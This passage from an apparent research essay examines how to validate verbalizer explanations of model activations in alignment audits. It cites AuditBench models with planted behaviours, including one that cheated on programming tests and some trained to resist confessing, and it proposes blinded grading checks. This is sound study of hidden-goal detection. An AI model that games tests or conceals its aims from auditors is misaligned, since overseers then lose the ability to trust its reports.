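Winning the game doesn't show that individual claims are accurate. An agent can read hundreds of false claims, ignore them, and win because of one useful phrase. Even that phrase may not have come from the activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the invented study and might mention reward-model biases whenever it detected chocolate in an omelette. This hardly matters for the game, because the copy's knowledge is a clue to what the target knows, but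 it matters to someone who wants to know what the target represented at that token. Researchers could check where the phrase came from by running this NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had been told to add chocolate. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, the phrase probably came from the verbalizer.

Losing an auditing game doesn't show that the claims are false either. In *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate each model with various tools and make ten guesses about its behaviour. In one version of a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. In other cases the agent failed to use helpful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse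 autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. On the models with the strongest training against confession, tools that read the model's internals slightly lowered the average success rate. An auditing game therefore measures the agent and the tool together, and a more capable agent could get a different result from the same explanations.

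### The case for reading without blinding

Many researchers would object that these controls are unnecessary because they use verbalizers only to get ideas, which they then test by other means. Šekrst and Geld connect this objection to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification, which holds that where a hypothesis came from has no bearing on whether it is true.

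The best example is the model that answered English prompts in foreign languages. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user's message had given any plausible reason to. The word "vodka" appeared later in the message, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

The researchers concluded that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. They guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. They didn't need a blinded grader for any of this. A matching test would have required them to fix a question in advance, and they didn't yet know what to ask. If they had misread the explanations, they would have lost the time spent searching the data.

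This argument is convincing when an independent check exists and someone carries it out. Hidden aims usually have no such check, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a hypothesis then remains unverified indefinitely. They also worry that a regulator might treat an explanation as testimony and a lack of alarming explanations as proof of innocence.

The second danger is easy to overlook. Further work on an alarming finding may show that it was a mistake, but an auditor who reads a few hundred explanations and finds nothing alarming has no lead to follow and usually stops there. The conclusion that the model is safe then depends on the explanations alone. Before relying on it, the auditor needs to know how often the verbalizer reveals the kind of problem they are looking for when it is present, which they can measure only on cases with a known answer.

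### When the full procedure is worth its cost

The procedure takes little work compared with building the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main phase of NLA training on the open model Gemma-3-27B. In the worked example, the matching task takes 240 judgements and the test of claims takes another 360. If each matching judgement takes two minutes and each claim judgement takes half a minute, a single grader needs about eleven hours. Building realistic planted cases will often take longer than the grading, especially if it involves training new models.

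It makes sense to run the procedure once for each verbalizer and each kind of claim, rather than for every explanation, and to repeat it after substantial changes to the model or the verbalizer. It is most valuable when explanations will influence whether to release a model, when someone plans to publish a rate such as the share of transcripts that show test awareness, or when no other method can check the claims. A researcher tracking down a bug can usually skip it and look at the training data.

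Between these extremes, a small blinded test can be enough. Before spending a week on an idea, a researcher can mix the explanation that prompted it with 19 explanations of similar transcripts, then show a colleague the original transcript and ask which explanation belongs to it. A colleague who guesses has a 5% chance of being right. If the colleague can't tell the explanations apart, the original one probably wasn't as specific as it seemed.
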